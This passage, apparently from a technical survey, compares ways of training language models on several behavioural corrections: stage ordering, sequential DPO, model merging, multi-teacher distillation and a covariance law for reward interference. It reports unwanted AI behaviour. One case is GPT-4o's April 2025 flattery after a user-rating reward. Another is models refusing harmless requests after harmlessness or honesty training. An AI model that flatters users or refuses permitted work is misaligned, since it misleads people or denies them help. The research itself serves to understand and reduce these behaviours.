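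Training a model on one skill can badly damage another, even when the two have little obvious conflict. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, web search, online customer service and instruction following, in that order. Its score on the 2026 AIME competition was 25.8 after the mathematics stage and 23.3 after search, then fell to 6.0 after customer service, slightly below the untrained model's 6.5. The instruction stage raised it only to 10.2. The search and customer-service stages each began with supervised fine-tuning to teach the model how to call tools, so this was not a pure test of reinforcement learning. But the search stage did little harm to mathematics, so supervised fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop after customer service.

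### Choosing the order

NVIDIA reversed the order of its training stages within three months. Its December 2025 models were trained on human feedback first and instruction following second. The researchers reported that swapping the two produced much worse results, but they gave no scores. They had also tried mathematics and code before human feedback, but moved human feedback to the front because it gave the mathematics stage a better starting point and shortened it. Their general rule was to train on broad domains before specialised ones, so that generic behaviour would not overwrite specialised skills.

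In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction-following training first and human-feedback training later for a model with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion active per token). Instruction training could lower the model's human-preference scores, while human-feedback training had a negligible effect on instruction following. When one stage harms the other's results much more than the reverse, it should come first so that the later stage can repair the damage. With the new order, the instruction stage also no longer needed the human-feedback reward model, and the early checkpoint could later serve as a teacher in a distillation stage.

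The damage had run in the opposite direction in the first model, where human-feedback training lowered the IFEval score by 20.7 points. For the later model, the human-feedback stage lasted about 30 updates instead of 800, used a different kind of reward model, and included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also trained only on answers with written-out reasoning. When Yang and colleagues also included direct answers, instruction following fell so far that they could not fully recover the earlier gains. So whether one correction damages another depends partly on the settings, and a developer who changes the settings may need a new order. Yang and colleagues similarly write that the best order is "not a universal constant", since it depends on how the particular model behaves and learns.

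Yang and colleagues also trained some domains together. After the instruction stage, they ran a joint stage of about 70 updates, with 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output (answers in a prescribed format). They mixed these domains because they saw no sign of interference in the scores and because the answers took similar amounts of time to write and check. Long documents had their own stage because mixing in other domains there had lowered unrelated scores. The researchers concede that a good order doesn't remove all the damage as the number of training environments grows, so they added the distillation stage.

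A developer can also estimate the best order from a few trial runs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, train a copy of the starting model on each task alone and measure how every other task's accuracy changes. They then predict the result of any order by assuming that these effects stay constant in proportion:

final accuracy on task A = accuracy after training on A × the effect on A of each later task,

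where the effect of task B on A is the accuracy on A after training on B alone, divided by the accuracy on A before training. In the made-up scores of the first section, the invention stage multiplied the score for not refusing harmless requests by 0.71 (from 58 to 41), and the over-refusal stage multiplied the invention score by 0.88 (from 85 to 75). If those effects hold in either order, correcting invention first leaves scores of 75 for invention and 92 for over-refusal. Correcting over-refusal first leaves 85 and 65. Invention should go first, for the same reason that NVIDIA moved instruction following forward.

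With ten corrections, this takes ten trial runs instead of one for each of the 3.6 million possible orders. Li and colleagues call the assumption a toy approximation. It fails in the two-parameter example because the damage one stage does depends on where the previous stage left the model.

The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four skills in the order the method selected: code, mathematics, question answering, then creative writing. Training in that order beat joint training on the same examples by an average of 6.2%. On question answering, it scored 52.2%, against 48.8% for joint training.

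Other experiments favour different orders. *Omni-Thinker* put open-ended writing last, but *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that training on chat before mathematics generally worked better than the reverse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tried all six orders of mathematics, science and a third domain, either puzzles or logic. Orders with mathematics before science consistently did better, wherever the third domain came. A developer can't learn from these comparisons whether to correct flattery before over-refusal, but could use the trial-run method to test that directly.

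### When one stage prepares for the next

Sequential training also helps when a model needs one skill to learn the next. In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to act as agents in simulated households, crafting tasks and word games. The first stage rewarded the model for following a plan written by a stronger model, the second for writing good plans itself, and the third for completing the task efficiently. The table gives average scores for three models on six tests.

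| Training | Average score | Change from the full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Following, planning, completing | 69.58 | – |
| All rewards at once | 67.27 | −3.32% |
| Planning, following, completing | 68.48 | −1.58% |
| Planning, completing | 66.66 | −4.20% |
| Following, completing | 66.57 | −4.33% |
| Following, planning | 67.81 | −2.54% |

Lu and colleagues attribute the joint run's lower score to conflicting signals. Early in training, the model can't yet follow a plan reliably, so a good plan may lead to a bad outcome, which makes the reward for planning misleading. The gap ranged from 1.0 point on Qwen3-8B to 3.2 points on Llama 3.1.

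However, the comparison is flawed because the staged run began with plans from the stronger model, while in the joint run the model had to write its own plans from the start. Some of the 3.32% may come from this help and not from the schedule. The order of the stages mattered less than whether training was staged or joint, since the loss from swapping the first two stages was only half as large. Unwanted behaviours also seldom depend on each other in this way. For example, a model can learn to stop inventing court rulings even if it still flatters people.

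Researchers have also sorted preference pairs from easy to hard, a form of curriculum learning, to prepare a model for harder material. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) trains image generators this way. It ranks the images for a prompt with a reward model and starts with pairs that are far apart in the ranking, where the better image is obvious. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models and sorts by the difficulty of both the prompt and the pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between the two answers' ratings, so a pair rated 9 and 3 is easier than a pair rated 7 and 6.

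All three methods sort the pairs within a single preference objective. They could help a developer order the data within the flattery stage, but they don't involve several behaviours, so they can't be used to decide which behaviour to correct first. Starting with easy material also doesn't always help when whole tasks are trained one after another. *GRID* (2025) compared orders of language tasks in prompt tuning, which leaves the model frozen and trains only a short set of numbers added to its input. Training on hard tasks before easy ones caused less forgetting than the reverse order.

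### Keeping earlier corrections in the loss

Sometimes each correction damages the other, and then no order avoids the problem. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, respond by changing the DPO loss of the later stage. Suppose a first stage has trained the model π₁ from the original π₀ to be helpful, and a second stage is to train π₂ from π₁ to be harmless. For each pair in the second stage, y_w is the more harmless answer and y_l the less harmless one. Write

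m₁ = log( π₁(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π₁(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ),

and define m₂ in the same way with π₂ and π₁. The new loss is

loss = −log σ(β·m₂ − α·β·m₁), averaged over all pairs.

When α is 0, this is ordinary DPO. The number m₁ stays fixed during the second stage because it comes from two frozen models. It is positive if the helpfulness stage favoured the answer marked as better in the harmlessness data, and negative if it favoured the other one. The weight of a pair in the gradient is proportional to σ(α·β·m₁ − β·m₂), so pairs on which the two requirements agree count for more than pairs on which they conflict. With α and β both at 0.1, as in the experiments, a pair with m₁ = 20 starts with a weight of 0.55 and a pair with m₁ = −20 starts with 0.45. The formula follows from maximising the new reward plus α times the old one, with a penalty for moving away from π₁.

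The developer needs only the probabilities that the earlier models give to the new answers, not the old training data. But the protection then covers only the prompts in the new data. Lou and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions, since people had ranked the same pairs separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Corrections for flattery and over-refusal would probably share few prompts.

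In the main test, Lou and colleagues deliberately made the conflict severe by adding harmless but useless refusals to the data. They trained Llama 2 models on helpfulness first and then on harmlessness, and put 200 safe questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. With ordinary DPO, it refused 62.5% of them after one pass through the harmlessness data and 46.0% after five. With the new loss, it refused none at any point. This is direct evidence that the harmlessness stage caused an unwanted behaviour, over-refusal, and that a loss term for the earlier helpfulness requirement prevented it.

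The protection limited helpfulness. Raising α from 0 to 0.05 lifted the helpfulness reward from 1.42 to 6.53 and lowered the harmlessness reward from 2.29 to 1.30. At α = 0.7, the rewards were 7.13 and −1.42. When requirements conflict, the developer still has to choose α, which sets the compromise much as a weight does in a joint loss.

Lou and colleagues also compared their method with a joint run. GPT-4 rated the sequential 7-billion-parameter model's answers better on 77.9% of questions in a helpfulness test and 55.4% in a harmlessness test. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the figures were 59.0% and 60.0%. But the joint run was a weak baseline. It merged the two rankings into one by putting harmlessness first, and when both answers were harmless, it picked the winner at random. This discarded the helpfulness ranking where it could have been used without conflict. Adding two DPO losses,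 one for each ranking, would have kept that information.

The new method worked less evenly over four stages. In an artificial test, each stage taught the model to include a different marker in its answers. After all four stages, the markers appeared in 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3% of answers, in order of training, and 50.3% of answers contained all four. With ordinary sequential DPO, the last marker appeared in 99.7% of answers and the first in 10.7%, and no answer contained all four. The new method's advantage was much smaller on real preference data for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. It won between 55% and 58% of comparisons with ordinary sequential DPO on the first three qualities and 49.4% on verbosity, which was trained last.

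*OrthAlign* (2025) addresses the same problem by keeping the updates for different preferences perpendicular to each other. In the linear models described earlier, perpendicular tasks caused no forgetting. Its models were trained on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, and improved on the strongest competing methods by an average of 5.30%, 3.25% and 4.47% respectively.

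## The case for correcting each behaviour separately and then combining

A developer can keep corrections from disturbing each other during training by making each one in its own copy of the original model. The flattery copy never trains on the invention data, so neither correction can undo the other, and the developer doesn't have to choose an order. Each copy can have its own settings, as in sequential training, and all of them can train at once. If the invention correction fails its test, the developer reruns only that copy, whereas rerunning an early stage of a sequence means rerunning every later stage too. Adding new requirements also takes less training than in joint runs. The four late corrections that took 100,000 examples in restarted joint runs take 40,000 here, because each copy trains only on its own data.

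The developer can also set the balance between corrections after training. A joint run needs the weight of each correction fixed before it starts, so trying different weights takes another run. With separate copies, the developer changes a few numbers, combines the copies again and tests the result. *Merge and Guide* (2025) argues that this flexibility matters most for goals that truly conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and recommends producing a range of models with different trade-offs for such goals instead of a single model.

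Some evidence suggests that correcting behaviours in the same training run does harm. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently come close to the performance of those trained on only one. But separate corrections must be combined in one set of parameters, where they can still interfere with each other.

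### Merging step by step

Write θ₀ for the parameters of the starting model and θᵢ for those of corrected copy i. Subtracting one from the other gives a *task vector*, θᵢ − θ₀, which lists how far the correction moved each parameter. The developer multiplies each task vector by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to the starting model:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ wᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀).

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in the flattery copy, 0.53 in the invention copy and 0.47 in the over-refusal copy. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and −0.03. Adding them to the starting value with weights of one third gives 0.52, and weights of 1 give 0.56. Small weights weaken every correction, while large ones can overshoot, as in the two-parameter example, where both corrections moved x.

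In this example the over-refusal correction lowered the parameter and the other two raised it, so the changes partly cancel. Sparsifying methods try to reduce this cancelling by deleting some of the changes before combining the rest. TIES drops the smallest changes, finds the prevailing sign for each parameter and averages only the changes with that sign. Here it would discard −0.03 and average 0.06 and 0.03 to get 0.045. DARE deletes changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate, so if it deletes half, it doubles the others. Model Breadcrumbs deletes both the largest and the smallest changes.

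Deleting single entries can break up patterns that run across a whole weight matrix. Other methods therefore use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix of changes as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, each the product of one column and one row. After training, one such method, TSVM, keeps the strongest patterns from each correction and adjusts them so that patterns from different corrections are perpendicular. *OrthAlign* has the same goal but works during training.

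### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of merging on behaviour. It compares 12 existing merging methods and three ways of mixing data, using ten preference datasets. The starting models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already had some training in behaviour. The researchers sorted the datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained one copy of the model on each group with DPO and then merged the five copies, two of which had therefore been trained on two behaviours together.

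Yang, Jin and colleagues also proposed RESM, which modifies TSVM in two ways. In each layer, it weights each correction by the size of its unusually large changes relative to those of the other corrections. It also keeps between 20% and 80% of the patterns in each layer, with more kept where most parameters barely changed.

The table compares RESM with the best data mixture, which used Hummer to limit conflicts between datasets. It also includes a sequential run, discussed below. The helpfulness score averages eight tests, mostly of skills such as mathematics and coding. HaluEval-Wild measures the percentage of answers without invented content, and Salad-Bench measures the percentage of safe answers. OR-Bench tests over-refusal with harmless requests that sound alarming, and a higher score means fewer refusals. The overall gain averages the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and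 harmlessness, where harmlessness is the mean of Salad-Bench and OR-Bench.

| Model and training | Helpfulness | HaluEval-Wild | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
| Llama, best mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16% |
| Llama, RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% |
| Llama, three DPO stages | 58.72 | 53.20 | 90.63 | 71.61 | 12.21% |
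| Mistral, starting model | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | – |
| Mistral, best mixture | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 | 1.53% |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 | 3.36% |
| Mistral, three DPO stages | 42.29 | 57.40 | 80.77 | 83.16 | 0.35% |

Merging did better than mixing on both models. RESM raised Llama's harmlessness score by 34.72%, entirely because over-refusal fell. OR-Bench rose from 26.97 to 69.27, while Salad-Bench slipped from 91.16 to 89.92, so the merged model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the starting model. If Salad-Bench alone counted as harmlessness, the overall gains would be about 2.9% for merging and 2.5% for mixing. The result would still be useful to a developer who wants to correct over-refusal, but it is weak evidence that merging makes a model safer. On Mistral, which refused far less to begin with, RESM improved both safety scores, and honesty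 fell slightly.

The results also depended heavily on the merging method. Only three of the 12 existing methods beat the best mixture on Llama, and three did on Mistral. TSVM was the only one that did on both, with gains of 13.00% on Llama and 2.45% on Mistral. Plain averaging gained 7.39% and 0.04%. All three mixtures scored higher than RESM on helpfulness for Llama. Yang, Jin and colleagues suggest that nearly every preference dataset rewards helpfulness along with its main target, so the copies contain several competing versions of that correction.

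Comparing the individual copies shows how the goals interact. Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other, while helpfulness training benefits all three goals. On Mistral, however, helpfulness training lowered the honesty score from 62.17 to 60.60. Harmlessness training lowered honesty by 5.1% on Mistral, but on Llama the drop was only 0.3%, or about one answer in 500.

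Honesty training lowered the harmlessness score by 3.4% on Llama and 5.2% on Mistral, even though both models gave safe answers more often on Salad-Bench. The score fell because both models refused more harmless requests, which lowered their OR-Bench scores from 26.97 to 21.95 on Llama and from 74.68 to 60.82 on Mistral. The made-up scores in the first section illustrate the same side effect.

For the sequential run, the researchers trained on helpfulness with honesty, then helpfulness with harmlessness, then helpfulness alone. This sequence used only three of the five groups of data, and it did better than the best mixture on Llama but worse on Mistral. Honesty scores fell after the first stage on both models. On Llama, honesty rose to 56.00 in the first stage, fell to 52.20 in the second and ended at 53.20, just below its starting point. On Mistral, it fell from 61.33 after the first stage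 to 57.40 at the end.

When the researchers instead trained copies separately from the starting model and merged them with RESM, the overall gains were 14.56% and 2.83%, and honesty scores were higher than after sequential training, at 54.50 and 59.15. The 12 existing merging methods did less well, with six beating sequential training on Llama and only one on Mistral.

### Merging before or after preference training

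Developers who use both supervised fine-tuning and DPO can merge after either stage. A year earlier, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested both options on Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy on safety data and another on general instructions, in six languages. They merged the copies with SLERP, which moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, so that the parameters don't shrink towards zero as they can in an average.

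The table gives the reduction in harmful answers and the percentage of general answers that GPT-4 preferred, both compared with the starting model.

| Training | Reduction in harmful answers | Win rate on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data (15% safety), ending with DPO | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only, ending with DPO | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then merging | 57.8% | 78.0% |
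| Supervised fine-tuning, merging, then DPO | 61.2% | 74.0% |

Merging last gave better general answers, while merging before DPO gave fewer harmful ones. Aakanksha and colleagues prefer merging before DPO for alignment, but neither order was better on both measures. Merging before DPO may help because the later training can repair damage done by the merge.

Both merged models beat the mixture on both measures, but so did the model trained on safety data alone. The mixture was therefore a weak baseline with DPO. The researchers also tried several merging weights but used a single proportion of safety data in the comparison mixture. The merging method again affected the balance. TIES applied after DPO reduced harmful answers by 65.1% but had a win rate of only 63.6%.

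### LongCat's fusion of experts

The Chinese company Meituan used merging on a model with 560 billion parameters. Its LongCat team reports in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) that mixing domains in reinforcement learning made training inefficient and worsened results. The team blames differences in answer length, which also caused trouble in DeepSeek's mixed run. Training one domain at a time helped somewhat, but the team found it slow and inflexible because returning to an earlier domain was hard once a later stage had begun.

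The team therefore trained separate experts in science and mathematics, in code, and in tool use. For science and mathematics, the limit on answer length was 64,000 tokens throughout training. For code, it started at 48,000 and rose in steps to 64,000 as the model's answers grew longer.

To combine the experts, the team rescaled their task vectors so that no domain dominated because its vector was larger. It then deleted some changes at random, as in DARE, and removed changes whose sign disagreed with the majority, much as TIES does. The team describes the result as nearly Pareto-optimal, meaning that the model could hardly improve in one domain without getting worse in another. But it gives no scores for the mixed run it abandoned, so we can't tell how much fusion improved on it.

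After merging, the fused model went through a further stage of reinforcement learning on general tasks, which the LongCat team added partly to prevent a loss of safety after fusion. The finished model refused harmful requests reliably, scoring 93.7% in one category and 97.1% in another, but a developer can't credit those scores to merging. The team trained the model's reasoning skills separately and did much of the work on behaviour in the shared final stage.

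### When merged parameters clash

The two-parameter example shows how merging can fail even when one model could meet both requirements. The task vectors are (1, 0) for correction A and (1.5, 1.5) for correction B, and the solution is at (1, 2). Reaching it requires a weight of −1 for A and 4/3 for B, which means subtracting a correction that worked. If the weights can't be negative, the lowest total loss comes from leaving A out. Because each correction was trained without regard to the other, no ordinary choice of weights combines them into the solution.

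Real models can interfere with each other much more severely when merged. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on code. As they gave the code copy more weight in the merge, the merged model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%. No weighting let the merged model match both copies in their own specialties.

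They also merged a copy that answers briefly with one that writes out its reasoning. Users should be able to switch between the two styles, but the switch mostly had no effect, and the merged model wrote long or short answers to everything, depending on which copy had more weight. This may matter for over-refusal, because a model must refuse some requests and answer others that sound much like them. Merging a cautious copy with a permissive one could raise or lower the merged model's caution towards both.

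Kim and colleagues attribute both failures to the copies drifting too far apart during training. They therefore train each copy on a mixture, for example 70% mathematics and 30% code in one and the reverse in the other. When merged, copies trained this way still scored well on both tests over a wide range of weights and preserved the difference between short and long answers. In the full method, they train for several short rounds, merging the copies after each round and starting the next from the merged model.

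This makes merging more reliable, but the copies are less independent. The flattery copy now needs data on invention and refusals, and a copy added for a new requirement would also need data on the other behaviours. The developer also has to decide how to mix the data for each copy. For modest amounts of fine-tuning, a merge with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 behaves roughly like a model trained on data in those proportions, so testing merges can replace many of the trial runs needed to choose a mix.

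### Several teachers, one student

On-policy distillation from several teachers, which DeepSeek adopted for V4, avoids adding parameters together. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for distilling five experts into one model. It reports that improving one domain often makes another worse in both merging and sequential fine-tuning, which it calls a "see-saw effect".

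NVIDIA's version is multi-domain on-policy distillation, a stage that Yang, Liu and colleagues added to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* to repair damage from earlier stages. For instance, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers tended to shorten the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics. The researchers chose a strong checkpoint as the teacher for each of three domains. The teacher for mathematics was the model from just after supervised fine-tuning, the teacher for general answer quality was a version of that model trained on human feedback, and the teacher for instruction-following and mixed-domain skills was the checkpoint that had completed those stages. All three came from the same supervised model as the student and divided text into the same tokens, so their probabilities were easy to compare with the student's.

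Each prompt goes to the teacher for its domain. If y_t is the token that the student writes at position t and s_t is the prompt plus everything written before it, the training signal is

a_t = log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π_student(y_t | s_t).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, a_t is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more probable. If the figures are the other way round, a_t is −0.69 and the token becomes less probable. When the two agree, a_t is 0. Training lowers

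loss = −average of w_t · a_t · log π_student(y_t | s_t),

with a_t held fixed while the gradient is computed. The factor w_t corrects for small differences between the software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model. It is set to 0 when their probabilities for a token differ by more than a factor of two. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a whole answer one reward, whereas distillation gives a separate signal for every token.

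This made training fast. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 91.0 after 25 steps. The table compares distillation with training on human feedback, using a newer version of ArenaHard.

| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
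| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Human feedback | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Human feedback | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The 52 steps don't include the teacher's earlier training, which used human feedback. So the comparison shows that a student can acquire a finished correction quickly, but not that making the correction separately takes less training overall. Each score also measures only one kind of skill, and none measures flattery or refusals.

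Distillation can also fail to transfer much. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter model, for skills such as instruction following, visual perception and general reasoning. Large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning took each specialist far from the starting model. The specialists averaged 73.67 in their own fields, compared with 70.10 for the starting model. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered in a single model. It includes the method from *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), which starts the student from a merge of its teachers and adjusts their contributions during training.

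| Way of combining the specialists | Share of their gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on their correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging their parameters with the starting model's | 24.1% |
| Plain distillation from several teachers | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best merging method | 42.3% |
| *No Pain, More Gain* | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | 97.0% |

Plain distillation did worse than the best merge. Liang and colleagues explain that a teacher's probabilities are hard to learn from when teacher and student assign high probability to different next tokens. Their method therefore starts from an average of all the models, which brings the student closer to every teacher. It trains mainly on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the original model does not. It gives every teacher equal weight, regardless of answer length, and uses a frozen copy of the merged model as an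 extra teacher to limit drift. A short final stage repairs any skill that still lags.

Removing the merged start lowered the share recovered after the main stage from 91.3% to 71.4%, and removing the frozen copy lowered it to 60.8%. So merging works better here as preparation for further training than as the final step.

Merging alone can be enough when the copies stay close to their starting point. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites experiments in which merging recovered most of the specialists' gains, and Liang and colleagues say the same of specialists trained only by reinforcement learning in a single domain. Correcting flattery or over-refusal might also need only small changes, which would favour merging, but none of these experiments tested those corrections.

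### The cost of several models

Training several copies need not take more computation than a joint run. Five copies, each trained on a fifth of the data, process about as many examples in total as one model trained on all of it. Small models also need only modest storage. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, and a LoRA adapter takes far less. The merged model is no larger or slower than the original.

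Distillation takes more computing resources because the teachers have to run during training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with 12 teachers of 250 billion parameters each. They couldn't all fit on the accelerators, so the Solar developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded one teacher at a time. At two bytes per parameter, the 12 copies take up about 6 terabytes. Liang and colleagues needed 585 GPU hours to combine their six specialists, in addition to the compute used to train them.

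Drawbacks like these give developers a reason to correct several behaviours in one copy of the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developers trained and tested them separately before distilling them into one student. This protects behaviour from the training on tool use, but the second expert would have to cover flattery, invention and over-refusal, so developers would still have to correct those together or in some order.

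## Do corrections trained together hold each other back?

Training each correction in a separate copy of the model keeps the corrections from interfering with each other during training, but combining the copies takes extra work. That work is worthwhile only if corrections trained together do interfere. Lu and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* by training language models on two or three rewards at once. Often one score fell while the others rose. They also derived a formula for predicting which score will fall.

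### The covariance law

In a joint reinforcement learning run, accuracy rises if the answers with high combined scores tend to be accurate. It falls when inaccurate answers tend to score higher overall, even though accuracy is part of the score.

Lu and Jiang prove this for an idealised training step. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, and s(y) the answer's combined score. The step maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. To do so, it multiplies each p(y) by e^(η·s(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a small η, this gives

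new p(y) ≈ p(y) · (1 + η·(s(y) − s̄)),

where s̄ is the average score. Multiplying both sides by the answer's reward r(y) for one objective, and adding up over all answers, gives

change in average reward ≈ η · Cov(r, s).

The covariance Cov(r, s) is positive if r tends to be high when s is high across the model's own answers, and negative if r tends to be low. With many prompts, the law uses the average covariance. If the score is w_A·r_A + w_B·r_B, the covariance for objective A is

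Cov(r_A, s) = w_A·Var(r_A) + w_B·Cov(r_A, r_B).

The variance in the first term can't be negative, so A declines only if the answers that do well on B do badly enough on A to outweigh it.

Suppose a model gives either a long, correct answer, which earns 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness, or a short, wrong one, which earns the reverse. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for conciseness, the long answer has a combined score of 0.4 and the short one 0.6. If 30% of the model's answers are wrong, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.042. The law therefore predicts that one step of size 1 will lower accuracy from 0.70 to 0.658. The exact figure is 0.656, since each step adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a wrong answer. After ten steps, accuracy is about 0.24, while the average combined score has risen from 0.46 to 0.55.

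The outcome changes if the model sometimes writes an answer that is both short and correct, which scores 1.0. Suppose 60% of its answers are long and correct, 30% are short and wrong, and 10% are short and correct. Accuracy again starts at 0.70, and its covariance with the score is negative, at −0.024. Accuracy falls to about 0.68 over the first two steps, then rises as short, correct answers replace the others, reaching 0.95 after ten steps. The covariance depends on the answers the model currently gives, so its sign can change during training.

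Something like the first case may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when GPT-4o became more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the model's primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, the primary reward might give a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer would then have the higher total only if the ratings had less than a third of the weight.

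Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days after launching it. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and the update also changed the model's memory and data, so the new reward may not have been the only cause.

### Accuracy, conciseness and clarity

Lu and Jiang's main experiments used mathematics problems and three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy requires the right final answer. Clarity requires a marked final answer and visible steps. Conciseness requires an answer shorter than the average of everything the model has written so far in training. That average falls as the answers shorten, so the reward continues to favour shorter ones.

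Lu and Jiang compared nine existing scalarization algorithms and their own method, COVER, on three small models. Five of the existing algorithms combine the rewards. The simplest, Linear, gives each reward a fixed, equal weight. The Lagrangian method raises an objective's weight while it misses a set target, and smooth Tchebycheff scalarization shifts weight towards objectives that are far below their best score so far. The other four combine gradients. For example, GradNorm sets the weights to balance the sizes of the gradients, while MGDA chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

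A run counted as interfering if one objective fell from its peak by more than both the noise and 15% of its range while another improved. Of the 30 runs, 19 interfered, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, Linear interfered, and PAMA failed to learn. With GRPO, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability, 21 of 30 runs interfered, all but one of them on the Qwen2.5 models.

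To check whether reinforcement learning alone was to blame, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each objective separately.

| Objectives trained | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
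| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

The joint model's final accuracy was a third lower than that of the model trained on accuracy alone. The two were close early in training, at 0.47 and 0.51, so slow learning doesn't explain the gap. The joint model then lost 0.141 from its peak, while the other lost 0.059.

The harm was one-sided, since clarity ended higher in the joint run than when trained alone. Conciseness training probably caused it. On its own, it cut answers to two tokens, whereas accuracy training also produced most of the gain in clarity. A run on accuracy and clarity without conciseness would have tested this, but Lu and Jiang don't report one.

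The joint run also did well on the equally weighted total it was trained to increase. Its three scores add up to 2.32, compared with 2.03 for the model trained on accuracy alone, although the comparison is rough because conciseness is measured against each run's own earlier answers. A developer who cares most about accuracy might therefore blame interference between the corrections when the actual mistake was giving conciseness equal weight.

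Other tasks showed the same pattern. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary's content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Among larger models, math accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

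On the instruction-following test IFEval, compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19, while a score called helpfulness fell by 0.04. That score is only a word count that reaches its maximum at 150 words, and the drop was barely larger than the variation between runs. Harmlessness, the only safety objective, was already at 0.999 before training, so it had almost no room to improve. These experiments are good evidence that rewarding short answers can damage skills, but they don't test whether correcting flattery makes it harder to correct fabrication or over-refusal.

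The covariance law had mixed success as a predictor. On IFEval, the covariance between helpfulness and the combined score was negative for 42% of prompts, far more than for the other objectives, and helpfulness did decline. In mathematics, the covariance for accuracy was negative for fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang explain that the law describes only a single step. That can't fully explain the fall, because a run is a series of steps, and the law predicts a small rise at each one if the covariance stays positive. The loss may have come from interactions between prompts, which the idealised step leaves out. That step changes the answers to each prompt independently, but in a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one can worsen the answers to another.

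### What reweighting recovers

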